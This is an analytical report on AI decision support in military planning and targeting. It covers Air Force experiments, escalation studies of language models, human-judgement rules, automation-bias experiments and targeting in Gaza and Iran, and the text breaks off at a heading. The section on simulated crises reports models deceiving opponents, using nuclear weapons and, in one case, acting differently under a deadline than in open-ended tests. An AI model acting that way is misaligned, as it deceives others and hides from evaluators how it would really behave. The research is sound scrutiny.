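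Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The tools chose weapons for targets that someone had already identified, which is only part of a plan. Major General Robert Claude said that not all the results were viable. He described the errors in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) as subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather.

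At 70 percent validity, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones. If an officer needed one minute to check each solution, checking them all would take 100 hours. The speed is useful only if the software can also rank the good options near the top. The developers had only two weeks to write these tools, and according to the Air Force, one change to an algorithm would have raised validity to more than 90 percent.

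Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in DASH 3, planners from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, only 48 percent of which were "viable and tactically valid". The best AI tool reached 97 percent. The organisers observed no hallucinations, though TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* had reported some in the previous round.

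The human score probably understates what an experienced staff can do. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and gave them to people trained mainly in air operations. One participant had two years of training and no experience with electronic warfare. The planners had about 20 pages to read beforehand and then an hour to solve the problems.

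The AI tools received the same documents, but the company behind the winning tool had reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. A headquarters at war would need someone to do that whenever the situation changed. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

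The 97 percent is also the score of the best of seven teams, and the Air Force published neither the other teams' scores nor the number of plans it graded. If all seven tools produced usable plans 90 percent of the time and graders judged 33 plans from each, the best of the seven would still score about 97 percent or higher roughly two times in three, by luck alone. A second trial of the winning tool on new problems would show whether it was better than the others or had won by luck.

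MASH came closer to real planning. One company's tool identified objects, another's matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and a third company's generated courses of action. The Air Force had not finished analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* described the event. Each tool's accuracy matters more when tools are chained. If each of the three is right 90 percent of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all three will be right 73 percent of the time.

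Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the July 2026 experiment moved towards game theory, and that Ohlund wants future rounds to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would resemble real command more closely, but the percentage of "valid" plans would then be less informative. Graders would have to compare plans with one another, perhaps without knowing which came from software, or play them against a human opponent.

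### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is the Defense Department's attempt to bring AI into planning at its largest headquarters. In March 2025 the department's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a prototype contract for the system, which was to serve Indo-Pacific Command and European Command first (DefenseScoop, 2025). The system combines Scale's agents with software from Anduril and language models from Microsoft. According to MeriTalk, the agents simulate wargames to refine proposed courses of action. By June 2025 Indo-Pacific Command was preparing to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy (Defense One, *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025).

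The main public figure on the performance of Scale AI's planning tool comes from the company's sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, which promises 36 percent less planning time. A news aggregator's summary, *Media Monitor* (2026), applies the figure only to mission analysis, the stage before anyone develops a course of action. It adds that an independent research organisation, which it does not name, found the quality of the work equal to or better than that of control groups. Neither page states how many teams took part or who graded their work. The claim is plausible and much more modest than the Air Force's, but it is not evidence about the quality of the plans.

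A system that both writes and simulates plans can also miss its own errors. If it wrongly assumes in both steps that the enemy will defend the nearest port, the simulation will not reveal the error. Losey reports that Air Force officials expect to use the same AI tools for both sides in wargames, although Niewood warned that adversaries may think differently. A headquarters could reduce this risk by having intelligence officers play the enemy, or by using a different model with different instructions.

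### How a ranked list steers a choice

*How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that the DASH 2 tools ranked each recommendation by the situation and the commander's intent. If a commander says "take the crossing quickly but preserve the force", someone has to decide how many points to deduct for a lost unit, just as someone sets the convoy planner's penalty for danger.

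COA-GPT's scoring rule shows how much this choice matters. Suppose Plan A destroys 15 enemy units, gets 10 friendly units across the river and loses 8, while Plan B destroys 12, gets 8 across and loses 3.

| Points lost per friendly unit | Plan A | Plan B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 210 | 185 | Plan A |
| 10, as in COA-GPT | 170 | 170 | Tie |
| 20 | 90 | 140 | Plan B |

The battle is the same in every row. A commander who sees only "1. Plan A, 2. Plan B" may take the ranking as a military judgement, although it depends on how much weight someone else gave to losing five more units. Software could show the ranking under several weights. If a small change in weight reverses the ranking, the commander has to decide how much those losses matter, because the software cannot.

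A list of options also influences a commander's choice by what it leaves out. COA-GPT had no commands for telling a unit to hold its fire or to wait until another unit had crossed, so plans that depended on these orders could not appear in its list, however the options were ranked. A long list may also offer little choice, since 300 solutions to one problem may be small variations on the same attack. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that he wants computers to help present commanders with the "highest quality menu of decisions". Commanders can judge such a menu only if they know what kinds of plan the software cannot produce.

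US Space Command tried to widen its options at a planning meeting in November 2025. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) describes four teams that each planned from a different starting point. One team assumed that the command was supporting others, and another assumed that others were supporting it. The teams switched AI tools on the second day, and staff checked the output. Different starting points probably produce more variety than asking one model for more plans, though the command published no measure of whether the extra options were any good. A simpler safeguard would be for staff to sketch their own options, including waiting, before they see the software's list.

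### Language models in simulated crises

Some advice concerns whether to use force at all. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, for instance, expect decision-support systems to suggest how a senior commander could mitigate or deter unusual enemy behaviour. When researchers tested language models on such choices in simulated crises, the results were worrying.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in simulations with eight invented countries. In each run, one model played every country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from waiting and negotiating to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was GPT-4-Base, which an armed force would be unlikely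 to use for advice because it lacks the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, working in teams, with language models that simulated those teams in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed considerably overall but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices. The simulated discussions were also unnaturally harmonious. A planner who uses a model to imitate a cautious ally or a reckless enemy should therefore check that the model behaves differently in the two roles.

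In both experiments, models had to choose from a list. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) instead let five models answer freely in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They asked the same questions repeatedly and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. All five models were inconsistent, and some pairs of answers recommended courses of action with almost nothing in common. Rewording a question without changing its meaning often affected the answer more than the model's built-in randomness did.

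Human staffs also disagree, so variation alone does not make advice bad. But an officer who asks the model once sees one confident answer and no sign that it might have given a different one. If it recommends a blockade, asking 20 times in several wordings would show whether it usually does so or did so only by chance.

Suppliers have long since replaced the models that produced these results. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 games in which they played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The models reasoned at length about their opponents' credibility and sometimes deceived them. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of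 the games, although all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model gave in to its opponent, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It was restrained in open-ended games and lost them, but when it knew which turn would be the last, it escalated and won most of its games. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look reliably cautious.

The higher rate of nuclear use does not show that models became more aggressive between 2024 and 2026, because Payne's games began in a crisis between nuclear powers, while some of Rivera's began in peace. Researchers would have to run old and new models through the same game to measure a change over time. Payne's models have since been replaced too, so even these results may not apply to the models a headquarters would use today.

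### From wargames to real advice

A model that launches a nuclear weapon in a game will not necessarily advise a general to launch one. The game's prompt casts the model as a national leader in a contest, and its training text includes many novels and strategy games in which such contests end in war. A staff officer would more likely ask for the risks of three options, and the same model could answer cautiously. However, Shrivastava's results on wording suggest that nobody should assume this without testing it.

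The game format also encourages action. A player who must choose something every turn gets many chances to escalate, and a scoring rule that rewards territory makes concessions look like defeat. Payne's models could have conceded, so the format doesn't fully explain their choices. But a real government can wait for weeks, call an ally or open a private channel, and few games represent these options well.

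Most of the simulations also left out the other people involved in a real decision. A commander who receives a reckless recommendation has planners who know it is impractical, lawyers who can object and superiors who must authorise it. These people could stop bad advice from becoming an order. They could not easily stop milder problems, such as a model that consistently leaves diplomacy off its list of options, because each list would look reasonable by itself.

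Human players also escalate. According to Paul Bracken's *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame whose players included senior officials, ended in a large nuclear exchange. Yet Reid Pauly, who examined records of 26 Cold War games in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), found American officials generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, so the models' behaviour can't simply be attributed to the setting. Payne's study had no human players, so it is impossible to tell how much of its 95 percent figure is due to the models and how much to the game.

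The simulations are good evidence that a model's advice on force can change with its role, the deadline and the wording of the question, but weak evidence of how often a particular military system would recommend escalation. A more useful experiment would give some human staffs an AI adviser and others none, include lawyers and superior headquarters in both groups, and compare their final orders. It should use the exact model and instructions that a headquarters plans to field, and run the same crisis with and without a deadline.

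## What the human-judgement requirement demands

A person has to decide whether to use force, whatever an AI system recommends. The United States, Britain and NATO each have a rule requiring this, and many other states want one in a treaty. The rules are worded differently, however, and an officer could satisfy some of them by clicking "approve" on a list of targets without exercising any judgement.

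### Four formulas

According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the American rule requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon can meet this design requirement even if its operator never exercises that judgement. A separate rule obliges the people who authorise or operate the weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The word "levels" implies that the amount of judgement can vary, and the department decides how much is appropriate.

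The department's AI principles also call for judgement and care and, unlike Directive 3000.09, cover most decision-support systems. NATO's principle uses almost the same words. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, quotes it as "appropriate levels of judgment and care; clear human responsibility shall apply". In that sentence, "human" describes the responsibility, not the judgement. An ally could therefore comply with the literal wording by naming an officer to answer for a strike that software had in effect chosen, though NATO presumably expects people to supply the judgement too.

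Britain's JSP 936 requires "appropriate human oversight". According to The Cove, wider British policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Under a 2022 policy paper, people could provide that involvement by supervising the system live or by setting limits on it beforehand, so Britain accepts human control that ends before the weapon is launched.

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. States have never agreed on a definition. Most definitions require a person to understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee the effects of an attack, and to be able to limit or stop it. According to The Cove, 42 states supported the phrase in a joint statement in September 2025.

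None of the formulas comes with a test, so the table gives only their likely effect in three cases.

| Case | United States | Britain | NATO | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crew switches an air-defence gun to automatic during a missile attack | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Usually permitted, because the crew can watch and stop it |
| A drone with no radio link hunts for tanks for six hours | Possible after senior review | Possible, if limits set beforehand are enough involvement | Possible, if a person is clearly responsible | Forbidden on strict readings |
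| An officer approves a ranked target without seeing any evidence | Outside the directive, but hard to square with the AI principles | Doubtful as "oversight" | Responsibility is clear; judgement and care are doubtful | Forbidden, if the standard extends to decision support |

American officials have declined to accept the term "meaningful human control" in UN talks because controlling a weapon is different from exercising judgement over its use. An operator might control everything a weapon does and still press the button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike. And a missile that steers itself may carry out a commander's intention better than one a person steers. In a 2018 paper for the talks, the United States also argued that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation.

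ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia want fewer restrictions on developing autonomous weapons.

The American argument is a good criticism of the word "control", but it doesn't show that "appropriate" is better. The officer who presses the button by reflex would fail a test of judgement only if someone had set the required level and checked whether the officer met it.

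### What the law of attack requires

The law of war is more specific than any of these formulas. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out three main duties. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but accepts the basic duties as customary law.

- **Distinction.** Attackers may direct attacks only at combatants, at civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time.
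- **Proportionality.** They may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive.

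Suppose a commander is considering a strike on a rocket battery beside a village. Software can help with all three duties.

| Duty | What software can supply | What the commander has to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | A match between the vehicles and known launchers, with the age of each photograph | Whether the evidence is good enough, and whether destroying the battery would still bring an advantage |
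| Proportionality | An estimate of how many people are nearby and what the blast would damage | How much the strike would help the operation, and whether the harm would be excessive |
| Precautions | Hours when fewer people are nearby, and weapons with smaller effects | Whether the troops under threat can afford to wait or take another look |

A single estimate can hide the most important information. Suppose the software predicts an average of two civilian deaths for each of two possible strikes. In the first, two farm workers near the target will almost certainly die. In the second, there is a 5 percent chance that 40 people are in a cellar under the target and will die, and otherwise nobody will. One more observation in the second case could show whether the cellar is occupied and prevent those deaths, so the duty to take precautions may require it.

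Military advantage and civilian deaths also have no common unit. A developer could program an exchange rate, such as no more than three expected deaths for each launcher destroyed. But destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a crowded supply point brings a greater military advantage than destroying one that has run out of rockets. Whoever sets a fixed rate makes the judgement before those circumstances exist.

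Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that commanders must exhaust all precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. She warns that over-reliance on computational models could displace the judgement this assessment needs and make civilian harm seem normal. This is a reason to limit the role of the models' estimates in the decision, but commanders still need them, because without any estimate they could easily overlook civilians who are out of sight, such as people in a cellar.

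### Whether the law requires a person to decide

In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that the law requires individuals to make the legal determinations in an attack. Software may inform these determinations but must not replace them. The ICRC describes someone who attacks solely on the basis of a system's output, without considering other reasonably available information, as a "human rubber stamp".

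The Protocol's wording supports this reading because it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The Defense Department's law of war manual also places the duties on people, not weapons. States disagree mostly about how specific a person's evaluation must be and how close to the attack it must come.

The UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons debated the human-judgement requirement in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The ICRC said that the law does not necessarily require direct control over a weapon, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Israel said people could exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Singapore said that air-defence threats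 may arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Bangladesh worried that allowing "indirect" control would make human involvement remote or procedural.

The argument that results matter more than who decides is serious for identification but much weaker for proportionality. A building either is a school or is not, so testers can measure whether software or officers recognise civilian buildings more reliably. If software did better, a rule that put the officer's opinion first might lead to more deaths. But no later event reveals whether expected harm was "excessive", so nobody could show that a machine judges proportionality more accurately. A court also cannot hold software responsible for a wrong answer.

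In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) go further than most states. They argue that existing law can be read to require meaningful human control over decision-support systems, even though a person formally makes each decision. They want this requirement made explicit in a treaty or, failing that, in national doctrine and military manuals.

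### UN and REAIM texts

A change in the expert group's draft reflects the dispute. In December, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026 the chair had changed the order to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that a person must control the system continuously. Britain said that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls an armed force may need. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one. "Human" now modifies only "judgment", whereas in the old phrase it could also apply to "control". NATO's principle limits the word's scope in a similar way.

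The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at that meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Before the adoption, Turkey had stated for the record its view that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript.

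ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed stricter rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This limit would rule out targets such as a civilian bus carrying troops. The bus is a military objective only while it carries them, and a weapon might strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

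By March 2026, over 70 states had backed negotiations based on the draft, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. On 21 November, the review conference agreed only to work on a possible accord until 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, ABC News reported. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

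Even a binding agreement on autonomous weapons might not cover software that only recommends targets. The UN discusses such software separately, under a 2024 General Assembly resolution on military AI. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for informal UN exchanges that June, warns that armed forces are bringing AI into decisions about how to weigh expected harm to civilians. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* calls on states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until there are rules for doing so.

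The ICRC's submission recommends limits on decision-support systems, not a general halt. It would keep them out of nuclear command and control and stop them from feeding recommendations directly into weapons that target people autonomously. It would also restrict each system to the tasks and settings for which it has been tested and legally reviewed.

The REAIM summits, intergovernmental meetings on responsible military AI, cover decision support as well as weapons. The non-binding blueprint from the 2024 summit in Seoul calls for appropriate human involvement and says that responsibility can never pass to machines. At the next summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration, also non-binding, but the United States and China did not.

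### Five conditions for judgement

Whichever formula applies, a person who must verify a target, weigh the harm and consider alternatives needs certain things to do so.

Human judgement first requires relevant information. Nobody can weigh civilian harm without an estimate of it, or verify a target without seeing the evidence. The ICRC recommends interfaces that show how inputs led to an output, how much weight each source received and how old the data is, without overwhelming the user with detail. It also wants developers to tell users about the limits of testing, for example if a system has only run in simulations.

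Reviewers also need time, and a headquarters can calculate how much. If an officer needs 12 minutes per recommendation to open the imagery, check its date and look for signs of civilians, they can review 40 in an eight-hour shift. If the software produces 100 per shift, the headquarters needs three officers or has to accept that some recommendations will wait.

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between time pressure that comes with the situation and pressure that commanders create. A nuclear missile, for example, typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. AI might detect it sooner, and staff could use the extra minutes to check whether the warning is real. In Gaza, by contrast, an anonymous Israeli source told journalists that targeting staff felt judged by how many targets they produced. The Israeli military disputes much of this reporting and describes its systems as aids to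 human analysis. The distinction matters legally because the law requires only feasible precautions. A headquarters that set its own quota would struggle to argue, as a crew under missile attack can, that it had no time for another check.

Competence includes knowing how the particular software fails, as well as knowing the law and tactics. An officer should know if an image classifier often mistakes lorries under netting for launchers, but doesn't need to understand its mathematics.

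A reviewer must also have the authority to reject the software's recommendations. Formal permission may not be enough, because the incentives favour approval. Amoroso and colleagues note that officers who override the software and are wrong take the blame themselves, whereas those who accept a bad recommendation can blame the machine. Commanders could reduce this pressure by treating rejections as a normal result of review and not measuring performance by approvals.

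Finally, the reviewer needs an independent way to check a recommendation. Without one, an officer can judge whether it is plausible but not whether it is true. Displaying the same photograph again does not provide an independent check. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV mentions a cheap alternative that targeting experts have in mind: an automatic comparison with public sites such as Google Maps that flags anomalies for a person to review. This could reveal that a supposed command post is listed as a school.

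### A planner with only a ranked list

The Cove describes a commander who receives a target recommendation from an ally's system at 02:47. The screen shows a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 of those seconds to give advice.

Suppose a planner sees only three possible strikes and their scores: 0.94, 0.91 and 0.72. The 0.94 might be the chance that the target is a rocket battery, the chance that the strike would destroy it, or a total that combines speed, cost and risk. The planner has no estimate of civilian harm, so cannot assess proportionality, and has no photograph or second source to check. The planner may have the training and the right to refuse, but has only the score as grounds for refusing one strike and approving another.

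Ninety seconds might be enough to approve the list lawfully if, for example, an intelligence cell had verified the targets hours earlier and a lawyer had reviewed the expected harm. The law lets commanders rely on their staff, and the list would then be a summary of human judgements. But the planner has to be able to see that these checks were done. If nobody verified a target, its ranking cannot take the place of verification.

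A better list would show, for each strike, the main evidence and its age, a range for civilian harm, and who verified the target and when. It would also include the option of waiting. The Cove suggests a spoken routine in which the operator states the recommendation, the score, the model and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each. This would reveal missing information but would not make the score more accurate. The Cove's proposed first question for the legal officer, whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, is more useful.

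A planner who is only choosing between convoy routes needs much less, and calling a driver who used the road that morning may be enough of a check.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

American doctrine anticipates a smaller role for people. The armed forces revised their joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified, but the latest public version dates from 2018, so outsiders depend on Bloomberg's account of the revision. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a shift from actions that people initiate to actions that AI initiates under human monitoring. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

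Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, explains the usual terms for the human's role. A person "in the loop" has to authorise each use of force. A person "on the loop" supervises and may have only a limited time to veto it. Bode warns that even a person in the loop can be there only for appearance, particularly if they enter at the end of a process that others shaped much earlier.

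The change matters most when there is too little time to review every recommendation. Suppose an officer can review 40 of 100 recommendations in a shift. If each needs approval, the other 60 wait. If the software acts unless someone objects, those 60 go ahead without review, including three mistakes if 5 percent of them are wrong. A mistake in moving a drone to take another photograph is far less serious than one in firing a missile, and the passages Bloomberg quotes do not make clear which actions the AI would initiate.

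The doctrine also warns the armed forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them. The revision expanded the material on reducing civilian harm.

The Pentagon's assurance that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" is consistent with the doctrine, because it describes current practice while the new chapter concerns the future. The assurance also covers only "critical" decisions, so the department can decide which decisions need a person. Under the doctrine, commanders are still responsible for the effects of operations in their area and for following the law of war, so a commander who only monitored the software would be responsible for the 60 actions that nobody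 had reviewed.

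## How well people review machine recommendations

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other available evidence should have led the reviewer to reject it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice that the reviewer should have trusted.

Trusting automated systems too much and wrongly rejecting their output have both contributed to military disasters. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated identification led to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) notes that Patriot units had an established practice of favouring the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified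 the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### The nine-country experiment

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and used the wings and tail to decide whether each one belonged to their own country or an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture.

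In most rounds, participants gave a first answer and then received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description. In control rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

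People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The advice was random and there were only two possible answers, so it should have contradicted the first answer about half the time. If people rarely changed an answer that the advice agreed with, they switched in nearly half of the rounds where it disagreed.

| Participants who received AI advice | Share who changed their answer |
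|---|---|
| Least background in AI | 20% |
| Moderate background in AI | 25% |
| Most background in AI | 16% |
| Got no practice rounds right | More than 25% |
| Got all five practice rounds right | 18% |

"Background" combines what people knew about AI, how much they had heard about it and whether they had used it. The estimates for background, which hold other characteristics constant, suggest that a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it more and a lot makes them rely on it less. People were also more likely to change their answer in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed in both time and visibility, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from time pressure alone.

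Participants followed the adviser most often when it was described as a well-tested human analyst. When it was described as still in testing, they followed the AI more often than the human, perhaps because they expected even unfinished software to do better than an untrained person.

Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was sometimes the correct choice. Among participants who had done badly during practice, those with the most background in AI were correct in nearly 70 percent of the changes that the researchers scored, compared with about half for those with the least background. A headquarters that only trained its staff to resist the software would lose such corrections.

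### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They call the results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

For the main comparison, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture could settle the answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent. These percentages understate the problem because they are based on all the rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and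 views of AI.

The figures for the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did this in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent, and conclude that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. But the cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the number of all easier rounds in which they should have received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524). The total therefore appears to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly, received advice that agreed, and had no reason to change the answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. The evidence that cadets reject good advice is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they resist bad advice better than civilians do.

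Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the experiment can't prove it. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, the civilians took the test three years earlier, and the cadets were better at the task before receiving any advice. They got 77 percent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The statistical adjustment covers practice scores but not motivation or selection. The cadets also weren't yet officers, and no lives depended on their answers.

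Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible if the label is accurate, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. Even a well-trained officer could therefore trust a system too much if the department overstates its testing.

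A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automated aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. As software makes fewer wrong recommendations, reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of them.

Both experiments also leave out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alarm. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving a definite recommendation, so the researchers could not see whether people wrongly take a lack of advice as reassurance.

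### Twelve minutes per recommendation

Suppose 20 staff each spend 10 hours a day reviewing recommendations, and the software produces 1,000 recommendations a day. That gives them 200 hours in total, or 12 minutes per recommendation. If 100 of the recommendations are wrong and the reviewers catch half of those, 50 wrong recommendations pass review every day. These figures are invented for illustration.

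The result also depends on how many correct recommendations the reviewers reject. If they reject 10 percent of the 900 correct ones, they approve 810 correct and 50 wrong, so about 5.8 percent of what they approve is wrong, down from 10 percent before review. Someone who flipped a coin for each recommendation would also catch half of the errors, but would reject 450 correct recommendations. A headquarters that reports only how many errors its reviewers caught has therefore not shown that they exercised any judgement.

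Staff who average 12 minutes per recommendation could spend 5 minutes on each of 800 that look routine and 40 minutes on each of the 200 that look difficult. This is a good use of their time only if most of the errors are among the 200.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The best-known claims about hasty review concern two Israeli systems. Lavender identifies people as suspected militants, and the Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Much of what the public knows about Lavender comes from anonymous testimony in *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call.

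Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the army had approved wide use of the system after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 percent correct.

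The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful.

The evidence that the Gospel makes recommendations is firmer, because the military said so on its own website in November 2023. It described the goal as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A complete match could mean that the software is excellent or that analysts approve everything. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that a targeting system in the 2021 war had produced 100 targets a day, whereas his forces had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. His statement is good evidence of the pace, but it doesn't cover the quality of review.

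Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders would accept under Israel's rules of engagement. That would place responsibility more with commanders than with hurried reviewers. Both explanations could be true, though, because a commander who accepts a lower standard of evidence also gives reviewers less to check. Neither the military nor its critics appears to have published review logs that could settle the question.

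Even so, the officers' figures allow a rough calculation. At 20 seconds per name, the illustrative staff of 20 could review 36,000 names in one day, almost the whole reported list. If 10 percent of the 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Confirming that a target is a man would remove any women listed by mistake, but would not detect a man whom the system had wrongly linked to a militant group. Nobody outside the military can tell how many of the 3,700 Israel attacked, or whether other staff checked the names more carefully.

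### The pace of the Iran war

Named American officials have confirmed that the United States used AI in the 2026 war with Iran, and Admiral Cooper has described its use publicly. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. A Washington Post report is the source of the more specific claim that Claude, used through Maven, helped generate and rank about 1,000 targets on the first day.

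According to Pentagon data cited by Kane and Chaudhry, the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. They put the initial pace at more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also cite a claim from a book about Project Maven that the programme has since raised targeting to 5,000 in a single day.

The illustrative staff of 20 would have about 35 minutes for each target at the average pace of the Iran war, 12 minutes at the pace of the first day, and less than two and a half minutes at 5,000 targets a day. Central Command presumably had far more people reviewing targets, and they could have checked many targets before the war began. There appear to be no public figures on how long they spent on each target or how many they rejected. The number of strikes is therefore a reason review might have suffered, but it doesn't establish whether it did.

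### The strike on the Minab school

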